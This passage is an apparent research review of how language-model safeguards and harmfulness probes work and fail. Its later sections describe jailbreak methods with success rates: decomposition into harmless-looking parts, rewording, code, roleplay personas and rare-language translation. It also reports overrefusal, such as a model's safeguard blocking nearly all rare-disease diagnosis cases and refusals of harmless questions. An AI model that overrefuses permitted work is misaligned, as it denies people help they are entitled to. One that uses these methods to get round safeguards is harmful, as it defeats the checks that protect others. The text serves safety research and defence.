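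Cui and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. One would expect this pattern if developers had mostly moved the refusal threshold up or down and had not improved the cues behind it.

A safeguard in commercial use can fail this kind of test badly. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a test of Claude Fable 5 on the rare-disease diagnosis cases in RareBench. Three other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, refused none of the cases and ranked the right disease first in 21 to 28 per cent of them. Fable 5's safeguard blocked nearly everything, and its score of 0.36 per cent is based on only six responses. Each block came before the model had written any text, so the cue must have been in the case description. The part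 of the description that triggered the blocks is still unknown, and identifying it would take controlled changes to the wording.

### Could a word counter give the same verdicts?

Before crediting a probe with recognising harm, researchers check how well a classifier does with the words alone. One common choice, naive Bayes, learns how often each word occurs in harmful and harmless training examples, and then adds up the evidence:

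score = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

The sum runs over the words in the request, and the classifier labels the request harmful if the score is positive. Suppose harmful and harmless examples are equally common. Suppose also that "kill" appears 20 times as often in harmful examples as in harmless ones, while "Python" appears 5 times as often, and "process" twice as often, in harmless ones. If the other words are neutral, the odds that the Python question is harmful are 20 / (5 × 2), or 2 to 1. The classifier raises a false alarm because it cannot link "kill" to its object.

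Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *False Sense of Security* for probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the model's last layer at the last token of the request. When the test requests came from the same datasets as the training requests, the probes were more than 98 per cent accurate. Naive Bayes, using single words and short word sequences, was between 84 and 100 per cent accurate, and mostly above 95 per cent.

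Similar scores show that the words in these datasets were almost enough to predict the correct labels, so a high score is weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording. The similarity does not prove that the probes relied on word counts.

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on new datasets. They had trained each probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On Dolly, a new set of harmless requests, accuracy stayed between 79 and 95 per cent. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two new sets of harmful requests, it never exceeded 44 per cent and was often close to zero. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 fell from 99.4 per cent accuracy on familiar data to 0.4 per cent on AdvBench. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the probe missed nearly all of them, while random guessing would have caught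 about half.

Sentence form probably explains part of this collapse. The worst results came after training on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions, which are questions, and harmless examples from Alpaca, which are mostly instructions. AdvBench also consists of instructions, so a probe that had learned to separate questions from instructions would score very well on the training data but classify nearly all of AdvBench as harmless.

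The result of such a comparison also depends on what the method is compared with. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well probes detected harmful requests when the surrounding text suggested a test. The probes' AUROC was about 0.39 higher than that of a list of stock refusal phrases, 0.08 higher than that of three safety classifiers pooled together, and only 0.02 higher than that of the best single classifier. Reporting only the first comparison would make the probes look far more impressive.

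Li and colleagues found cues unrelated to harm in their earlier tests. Some prompts included item numbers that correlated with the correct label. In another test, which changed the persona in the conversation, response length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.995 for one model. A probe could have scored well in either test without using the content of the request, so researchers compare probes with baselines based on length as well as baselines based on words.

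A safeguard may not understand a request's purpose even when keywords are poor predictors of its refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined refusals of requests from people who defend computer systems. Keywords predicted these refusals barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.572. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, reached 0.827. The models seemed to react to the general subject of cyberattacks, which defenders have to discuss, so replacing one alarming word would do little to prevent a refusal.

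### Harmless content in the same sentence form

A more direct test is to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while preserving its grammar and length, which Wang and colleagues did using GPT-4o. For example, a request about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should not flag such a sentence.

The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these harmless substitutes and flagged the rest. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the substitutes, changing the phrasing but keeping the harmless meaning, and accuracy largely recovered. The table shows the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

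| Model | Original data | Harmless substitutes | Paraphrased substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The meaning was harmless in the last two columns, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Alarm words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, which include the one about the Python process.

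The pattern held when Wang and colleagues read an early or middle layer instead of the last one, when they replaced the classifier with a small neural network, and when they used base models without chat training. The problem therefore seems to come from what the training data rewarded rather than from one design choice.

However, the substitution test shows only that sentence form is enough to set off a probe, which could also react to harm. Paraphrasing might also have raised accuracy on harmless sentences only because these probes tended to call unfamiliar text harmless, even when it was harmful. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would test this. If the probes missed the paraphrased versions, they would be treating new phrasing as safe.

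Xue and colleagues' graded rewordings apply similar logic to trained refusal, and there too harmless remainders of harmful requests drew refusals.

### Removing the words that predict harm

Researchers can also keep a request's purpose the same and remove its most informative words. *The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, did this with probes on several models, and the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

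An AUROC below 0.10 means that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one less than a tenth of the time. The probes still separated the two classes but ranked them the wrong way round. If they had lost their information, AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5, the value for guessing. Reversing their scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90, but in practice nobody would know to do that, so a monitor with this fault would flag the harmless requests first.

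Removing alarm words can reverse a detector's ranking. Suppose a detector adds 5 points for an alarm word and subtracts 1 point for "write", which was more common in its harmless training examples. In the test data, every harmful request contains both, and the harmless ones contain neither. Harmful requests score 4 and harmless ones 0, so AUROC is 1. Without the alarm words, harmful requests score −1 and harmless ones still score 0, so AUROC is 0. The weight on "write" was misleading from the start, but the 5 points for the alarm word outweighed it.

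The collapse shows how heavily the probes depended on those words. The models' activations may still contain information about purpose, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples most easily. In a small pilot from the same study, probes trained on pairs with shared vocabulary did much better on new pairs of that kind.

### Pairs that share vocabulary but differ in purpose

In XSTest, words such as "kill" appear in both the harmless and the harmful version of a question, so the word alone can't separate them. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses this property to answer Wang and colleagues. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest's questions for four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then tested each probe on types of question it had not seen in training, together with their harmful contrasts.

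The probes reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The probes therefore used information that word and letter patterns didn't capture, at least in this test. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with a different method. Their probes scored 0.87 to 0.89 on harmful and harmless requests from an outside source, compared with 0.61 for word counts.

When Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on OR-Bench, their advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, and the classifier scored 0.64. The share of prompts flagged at the probes' default threshold shows where they made errors.

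| Prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Toxic (OR-Bench) | 59–81% |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0–3% |

The probes almost never flagged ordinary instructions, so they weren't flagging at random. But they flagged roughly a third of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the toxic ones. Tsatsos concluded that the probes responded partly to something beyond the wording and partly to the appearance of harm. The false-alarm figure may be slightly too high if the hard subset contains mislabelled prompts.

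Much of the disagreement between Tsatsos and Wang et al. stems from differences in training data. Wang et al. drew harmful and harmless examples from separate collections that differed in vocabulary and sentence form, and their probes learned those differences. Probes trained on XSTest's matched questions, which removed the easiest shortcuts, were better but still far from reliable.

Thresholds may also explain some of the missed harmful requests. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's harmful questions and found that it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because those prompts received lower scores overall. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a similar shift in scores could explain some of the near-total misses they found, even if the ranking of harmful requests above harmless ones was partly intact. That would be a less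 serious fault, since a defender can reset a threshold with a few labelled examples. A badly set threshold can't explain the AUROC below 0.10 in *The Illusion of Intent*, because AUROC depends only on ranking.

Developers have begun to use the same kind of pairs in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a monitor whose training data include 155,769 harmless twins of harmful prompts. Each twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the sensitive vocabulary, but changes the purpose to one of nine legitimate kinds, such as history, journalism or statistics. This might help in biology, where *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that some probes become so sensitive to technical terms that they flag harmless requests from professionals.

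Like the training remedies for overrefusal, these pairs include few harmful requests phrased in harmless-sounding words. The harmful half of an XSTest pair contains the alarming word, and many of HaloGuard's harmful prompts contain one too. A safeguard can therefore do well on these pairs and still miss the requests that a careful attacker would send.

### Typing errors

A typo doesn't change the purpose of a request and usually doesn't change how a model interprets it, so a probe should classify the request the same way with or without the typo. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, using a probe trained on requests from 29 public datasets. With the false-positive rate held at 1 per cent, the probe caught 97.4 per cent of malicious messages. After about three ordinary slips per message in spelling, capitals or punctuation, it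 caught 85.4 per cent, missing more than five times as many as before.

Typos lowered AUC only from 0.998 to 0.993, which masked a large drop in performance at the strict threshold that a real monitor would need. David and colleagues found that resetting the threshold could not fully restore performance, because typos lowered the scores of malicious messages more than they raised those of harmless ones.

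The cause was the position of the token the probe read. A typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by roughly 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell to less than 15 per cent of its original size within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point to those typos, but lost between 4 and 17 points when typos were spread throughout the text. The single-token probe also did better when it read a token further past the end of the user's text, which matters for probes built for deployment.

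Before adding any typos, David and colleagues also tested five probe designs on datasets left out of training. AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. Although these probes were trained on far more varied data than Wang and colleagues' probes, their performance still dropped considerably on an unfamiliar source.

### What published refusal rates measure

Developers and researchers often support safety claims with the share of harmful test requests that a model refuses. That share depends on the cues in the test requests. In *Intent Laundering*, published in February 2026, Golchin and Wetter audited two of the most influential test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. More than 5,700 papers cite these two or the main datasets derived from them.

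Golchin and Wetter listed the most frequent words and phrases in the combined data. Alarm words such as "steal" dominated the list, along with phrases such as "without getting caught", whose individually harmless words together signal bad intent. They argue that even a minimally skilled attacker would avoid such language. Their evidence for this is indirect, since they did not compare the data with records of real misuse, but the wording is plainly unlike that of someone trying to escape notice.

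The audit also found many near-duplicates. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests were nearly identical to another. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only 11 per cent were unique, compared with almost 94 per cent of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16 per cent at the looser threshold, compared with 3.5 per cent in the mathematics sample used for comparison.

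Duplication makes a refusal rate look more precise than it is. For a rate of 97 per cent, 520 independent requests would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If repeats left the set with only as much information as 100 independent requests, the margin would be about 3.3 points. The alarm words are a bigger problem because they raise the refusal rate, and adding more requests of the same kind would not correct this. When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarm words but kept the harmful purpose, models that had refused nearly all the requests answered most of them.

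A refusal rate of 97 per cent on AdvBench therefore shows that a model refuses obviously harmful requests, but it puts no upper limit on how many less obvious ones the model would miss. One of the more hopeful results from Wang and colleagues has the same limitation. When they asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right about 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of those in AdvBench and HarmBench. The models did better than the probes on the same data, but the requests contain so many alarm words that the result can't show that the models would recognise harm without them.

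Overrefusal rates are also hard to interpret when they combine a model's refusals with blocks by a separate classifier. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Jordan recorded that a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while the model refused 6.2 per cent. A combined rate would make the model look far more cautious than it was. Retraining the model could remove only its own refusals, which were the smaller part of the problem.

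The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Röttger and colleagues found that people judged GPT-4 to have fully or partly refused 8.4 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions, while a search for stock phrases gave 13.2 per cent. When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the hamster, and the search counted the reply as a refusal.

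Even an accurate refusal rate can rank models in the wrong order. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set applies the same task to three targets in turn: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and either a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal controls. On these 141 requests, the refusal rates of 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

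A high rate might reflect careful attention to risk or a habit of refusing anything about biology. To tell these apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which in this setting is

J = (share of high-risk requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a J of 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 per cent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting high-risk requests, which suggests more false alarms. J is not a full safety score, because the study's high-risk requests also describe legitimate research and refusing them is not always right.

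On a sample of 36 requests, changing only the system prompt shifted the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models tested by 27 to 87 percentage points. The two Anthropic models' rates moved by at most 7 points, and 99.8 per cent of strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take these results as a sign that a fixed safeguard in Anthropic's service was making most of these decisions. If so, the published refusal rate describes that safeguard more than the models behind it.

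## Does a model recognise harm that it does not refuse?

A model may answer a harmful request because it missed the harm, with activations that looked the same as for a harmless request, or because its activations clearly indicated harm but did not lead to a refusal. The answer alone does not show which happened. The two faults need different fixes. In the first case, the model needs to learn to detect the harm. In the second, its activations already contain information that a defender could use.

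Researchers say a model recognises harm if they can read the harmfulness of a request from the model's activations, or if the model calls the request harmful when asked. Neither test shows that the model uses this information when it answers the request.

### Concepts as directions

A model's activations form a list of numbers for each token at each layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If harmful requests tend to lie in one part of the space and harmless ones in another, the direction from the harmless group to the harmful group is a direction for harmfulness.

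The usual way to find it is the difference of means. Let μ₁ be the average activation over a set of harmful requests and μ₀ the average over a set of harmless ones. The direction is their difference, scaled to length 1, and the score of a new request x with activation h(x) is its position along that direction:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose each list has only two entries. The two harmful requests lie at (3, 5) and (5, 5), with an average of (4, 5), and the two harmless ones lie at (0, 1) and (2, 1), with an average of (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 5.8 and 7.0 and the harmless ones score 0.8 and 2.0, so a threshold of 3.9 separates them.

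A second direction, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to v. Moving the first harmful request five units along it, from (3, 5) to (7, 2), leaves the request's harmfulness score at 5.8. If this second direction represented refusal, a model's tendency to refuse could change a great deal while the harmfulness score stayed the same.

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so we would expect a value near zero for unrelated concepts. Concepts with perpendicular directions can still occur together. For example, a model could give every harmful request a high score on both directions.

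### From one refusal direction to two readings

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction tied to refusal, and shifting activations along it changed whether the model refused. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga after such a shift. Later work complicates this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts separate directions for different kinds of request that a model should decline. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that in models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal depends on that reasoning as well as on the activations.

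Arditi and colleagues derived their direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the direction could have represented harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

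The researchers read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, a chat-template token that follows the user's text (often called the end-of-turn token). At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, requests lay closer to others that got the same response, whether an answer or a refusal. In Llama-2, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

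Two readings give four combinations.

| Judged harmful? | Refused? | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A correct refusal, if the judgement is right |
| Yes | No | Harm that the model recognised but did not act on |
| No | Yes | Overrefusal with some cause other than perceived harm |
| No | No | Ordinary help, or harm that the model missed |

An attacker can succeed through the second row or the fourth, but the activations contain a warning only in the second. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) provides some independent support for the third row. It found that the activations for harmless requests Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused lay among those for requests it answered, away from those for harmful requests it refused.

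Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model replied "No". After a shift along the harmfulness direction it replied "Certainly", but after a shift along the refusal direction it still replied "No".

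The second half of this result is weaker than it looks. Commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, it would produce "No" however the model judged the cake.

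Replications have been mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) again found the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly perpendicular in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with a cosine of 0.16. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B, but a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared under a stricter test that compared it with a random direction. Refusal clearly depended on harm in only two of four models, and for one of those the evidence was only a correlation. In a third, refusal followed moral content more broadly.

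The difference between the two positions has held up better. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models with up to 32 billion parameters after further training on harmless data, which can weaken refusal as a side effect. A probe fitted before that training still separated harmful from harmless requests when applied to the request itself, but at the last token of the template, its readings changed as refusals declined. Probing only that last token would have wrongly suggested that the models had lost the distinction.

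### Harmfulness over a conversation

All these requests were single messages. In a multi-turn attack, the harm may build up over several messages, so it is less clear where to look. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three families of attack (Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming) on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They built their directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested them on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection. They gave the models four versions of the context to find out where the signal came from.

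| Version | What the model read | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole conversation so far | The combined effect of history and latest message |
| None | The latest message alone | Signs of harm in that message |
| Neutral | Harmless filler turns, then the goal stated outright | The effect of conversation length |
| Compressed | The whole conversation as one message | The effect of dividing it into turns |

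Harmfulness was hard to detect in the early turns and easier in the middle and late turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. AUROC was generally highest with the full conversation and fell when the history was removed, so the signal did not come only from the latest message. A direction learned from one attack family worked moderately well on the others, though the directions were not very similar. Harmfulness aligned only weakly with refusal. Husieva and Alvarez concluded that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

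The results have other possible explanations. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that the harmful purpose may simply be more explicit in later turns. The drop in AUROC without the history is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that the last message alone reveals the purpose. But the history includes the attacker's earlier messages and the model's answers, which may also be explicit. A classifier using only the text of the full conversation might have improved from turn to turn in the same way, but the study compared directions with one another, not with such a classifier.

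The harmful and harmless conversations also differed in ways other than harm. The multi-turn direction came from attacks for harmful goals and from ordinary dialogue for harmless ones, so it could partly reflect how attack conversations are written. The test goals also differed widely in subject. One harmless goal was to explain why Napoleon invaded Russia, while the harmful ones included openly criminal requests. Some of the separation probably came from topic and wording, because probes are very sensitive to vocabulary.

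For the comparison with refusal, Husieva and Alvarez contrasted attacks that a judge scored as successful with attacks that failed, rather than answers with refusals. An attack can fail without a refusal if the answer is vague or wrong. Two directions with a low cosine could also have a strong causal link, because later layers can turn one direction into another. The token position is somewhat unclear too, since the abstract places the growing separation at the end-of-turn token, while the methods section places the harmfulness analysis at the last token of the user's message.

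An earlier experiment seems to contradict the main finding. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo conversations with Llama-3-8B and a version hardened against attacks. They trained probes on single exchanges, where the probes were more than 99 per cent accurate, and then applied them to the final harmful answer. The more of the conversation the model was given, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probes classed as harmful.

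Both results can be right. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the tokens of the answer with probes that had not been trained on long conversations, whereas Husieva and Alvarez got their best results by reading the user's side with directions learned from such conversations. Harmful and harmless conversations could remain separable while moving to a region of activation space where a detector trained on single messages no longer tells them apart. A defender using that detector would then miss the harm even though the model's activations still distinguished it.

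### Where the link to refusal breaks

Translating requests is a cleaner test than varying the conversation, because translation changes a request's form and is meant to keep its content. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in languages common on the web, but 43.9 per cent in languages that each make up less than 0.1 per cent of a large web collection. They refused only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests in the rare languages, so they had not become generally erratic.

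A harmfulness direction learned from common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in rare languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most cases. But harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful scores fall from 5.8 and 7.0 to 2.8 and 4.0, while the harmless scores stay at 0.8 and 2.0. Every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1, but the old threshold of 3.9 now misses the harmful request that scores 2.8.

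Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to adjust a classifier, and strengthened the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier flagged a request. Refusals of harmful requests in the rare languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8 to 12.7 per cent. This is better evidence than separability alone, because changing the harmfulness signal changed what the models did.

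The classifier had flagged 68 per cent of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, but only 6 per cent of those that Gemma still answered. The title's claim of "action failures" therefore fits Qwen's remaining errors much better than Gemma's, although Gemma's activations may have contained information about harm that this classifier missed.

Refusal can also fail at a later stage. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) identified a direction for a compliant persona, a character that does as it is told. Strengthening it in Llama-3.1-8B reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent. Cancelling the persona signal in a late layer brought refusals back to 96.8 per cent, while cancelling a random direction had no effect. The persona and refusal directions were close to perpendicular (cosine −0.18), so the persona did not simply subtract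 from refusal. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computed a refusal signal but that the persona kept it from reaching the output.

Only some of the lost refusals became harmful help. Zhong and Li classed 42 per cent of the responses as getting past the refusal and 56 per cent as degenerate, a category that includes incoherent text. They changed the activations directly, which a user of a commercial service cannot do, and did not measure whether the model still represented the request as harmful. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured this for prompt-based attacks in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They found that the contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins.

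A similar gap appears in behaviour. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone-operating agents on 144 harmful tasks. The agents often identified a task as harmful when asked to judge it, yet carried out tasks of the same kind when told to do them. In the two models examined, safety-related units were much less active when the model carried out a task than when it judged one. A model may therefore make little use of its ability to recognise harm when it is following an instruction.

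### Readable information and used information

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, even an accurate probe may reveal little about behaviour, because later layers may never use the information it detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the features most closely matching a probe for true and false statements were not the best guide to what drove the model's behaviour. Features chosen for both how closely they matched the probe and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as features chosen for their match alone.

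Models can often work out the meaning of a harmful request in an unfamiliar script but fail to use it when they respond. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared harmful requests in their normal script with the same requests in another script. Qwen3-4B refused 94 per cent of the Arabic originals and 5 per cent of the rewritten ones. When asked to pick the meaning of a rewritten request from four similar options, it was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Most of the responses that replaced refusals were off-topic, and only 1 per cent of the 12,000 responses across ten models contained specific harmful content. A missing refusal therefore does not by itself show that the model recognised the harm or assisted with it.

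Some attacks do make the harm harder to detect. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three successful attacks. A persona attack lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading intact. A rewording attack lowered the harmfulness reading, while the refusal reading stayed active. An attack using computer code lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

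The rewording result is the most relevant to refusal-trigger minimisation, because both change the wording of a request and keep its purpose. It suggests that such an attack could belong in the fourth row of the table, where the model does not recognise the harm, rather than the second. It also shows that an active refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. However, the harmfulness reading returned once the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack.

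The size of the models tested limits all of this evidence. The experiments on conversations, languages and personas used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues repeated parts of their work on models with 70 and 72 billion, but outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models. A stronger model might detect a hidden purpose earlier, and its developers may have made it more likely to refuse when it does. It might equally be better at following the disguised request.

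### What a defender could do with the signal

If models often recognise harm without refusing, a defender can try to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activate the harm and refusal directions together, both at the prompt and during the answer. A separate term in the training objective kept the models' behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. The table compares the results for Llama-3.1-8B with those of ordinary refusal training on the same data.

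| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Coupled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, four attacks | 43% | 16% | 9% |
| Success of the rewording attack | 47% | 5% | 6% |
| Success of the code attack | 35% | 46% | 29% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 11% | 24% | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training cut attack success but more than doubled overrefusal, much like the remedies that only trade one problem for the other. Coupling the directions reduced both. Some of this improvement may come from the term that protected harmless requests, which the ordinary training lacked. The defence helped least against the code attack, as expected if that attack's prompts gave the training little harm signal to strengthen. Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

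A defender can also leave the model unchanged and act on its harmfulness reading directly. Zhao and colleagues built a detector this way that caught 75 per cent of persuasion attacks on one model, while a separate safeguard model caught 17.8 per cent. The experiments suggest that such a monitor should take readings at the request as well as at the end of the prompt, since the last token can reflect the coming response more than the harm. It needs examples from long conversations and from each language it will be used on, because the scores shift even when harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. It should also keep taking readings while the model writes, in case the harm becomes detectable only then.

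Changing the instructions is sometimes enough to make a model use what it can work out about a request. When Bin Safi asked models to decode a rewritten request and then respond to their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. The increase was larger where the models decoded better.

These repairs can work only if the model's activations carry a signal of harm. In an ideal decomposition attack, the early messages would reveal nothing about the harmful purpose, so the activations could not encode it. A better link between recognising harm and refusing could help only once the conversation as a whole starts to point to the goal.

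## How much does hiding the purpose help an attacker?

An attacker who splits a goal into harmless-looking parts gives a model less reason to refuse, but someone then has to devise the parts, judge the answers and put them together, and may do it badly. Three studies measured whether splitting is worth the extra work. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used exam-style questions about biology and computer security. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a benchmark in which agents use the databases, file stores and messaging systems of a simulated workplace. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which also proposes a detector, delivered the same two harmful projects in three ways.

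The success rates from these studies can't be compared directly, because each study used a different baseline and a different definition of success.

| | Brown and colleagues | Kothamasu and colleagues | Isak and Dressman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Multiple-choice questions | Harmful acts in a simulated workplace | A phishing kit and an incendiary weapon |
| Baseline | The question, asked openly | The whole task, stated openly | The same parts, all in one prompt |
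| Who wrote the parts | A small language model | GPT-4o | A human expert |
| Success | The right answer | Every required change made | Half the points on a scoring list |

### What the attacker gains over a weaker model

Because an answer adds little if the attacker could have got it elsewhere, Brown and colleagues measure what they call misuse uplift:

uplift = (success rate with the strong model's help) − (success rate with a weak model alone)

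In this setup, the attacker has access to two models. The weak one is an open model that answers anything but lacks the knowledge for hard tasks. The strong one is a commercial model that has the knowledge but refuses harmful requests. The attacker uses the weak model to split a harmful task into parts and combine the answers, and the strong model only to answer the parts.

Most existing tests can't measure uplift in this sense. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks in HarmBench, most weak models scored above 80 per cent with a simple jailbreak, which leaves little for a strong model to add. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, without refusing, so an attacker has almost no refusals to avoid. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of new questions and kept those that Claude refused, that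 weak models usually got wrong, and that three strong models with few refusals answered the same way. This left 50 questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity.

The table shows the share of the biology questions that attackers got right. Each attack could call the strong model at most twelve times per question.

| Strong model | Asked openly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
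| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting made the largest difference for GPT-5, which refused most of the openly harmful questions and resisted the jailbreaks best. It worked about as well as the best jailbreak on the two Claude models and less well on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

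The jump from 1.3 to 50.6 per cent overstates how much GPT-5 contributed, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, while guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. The small model got between 28 and 33 per cent right when it did everything itself, including answering the parts, so GPT-5's answers added about 20 points. They did not add more partly because GPT-5 answered only 48 per cent of the parts, many of which evidently still contained refusal triggers.

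Splitting can also reduce accuracy, as it did on WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer anyway. This suggests that the attack works by getting around refusals, and that an attacker has no reason to use it on questions the model would not refuse.

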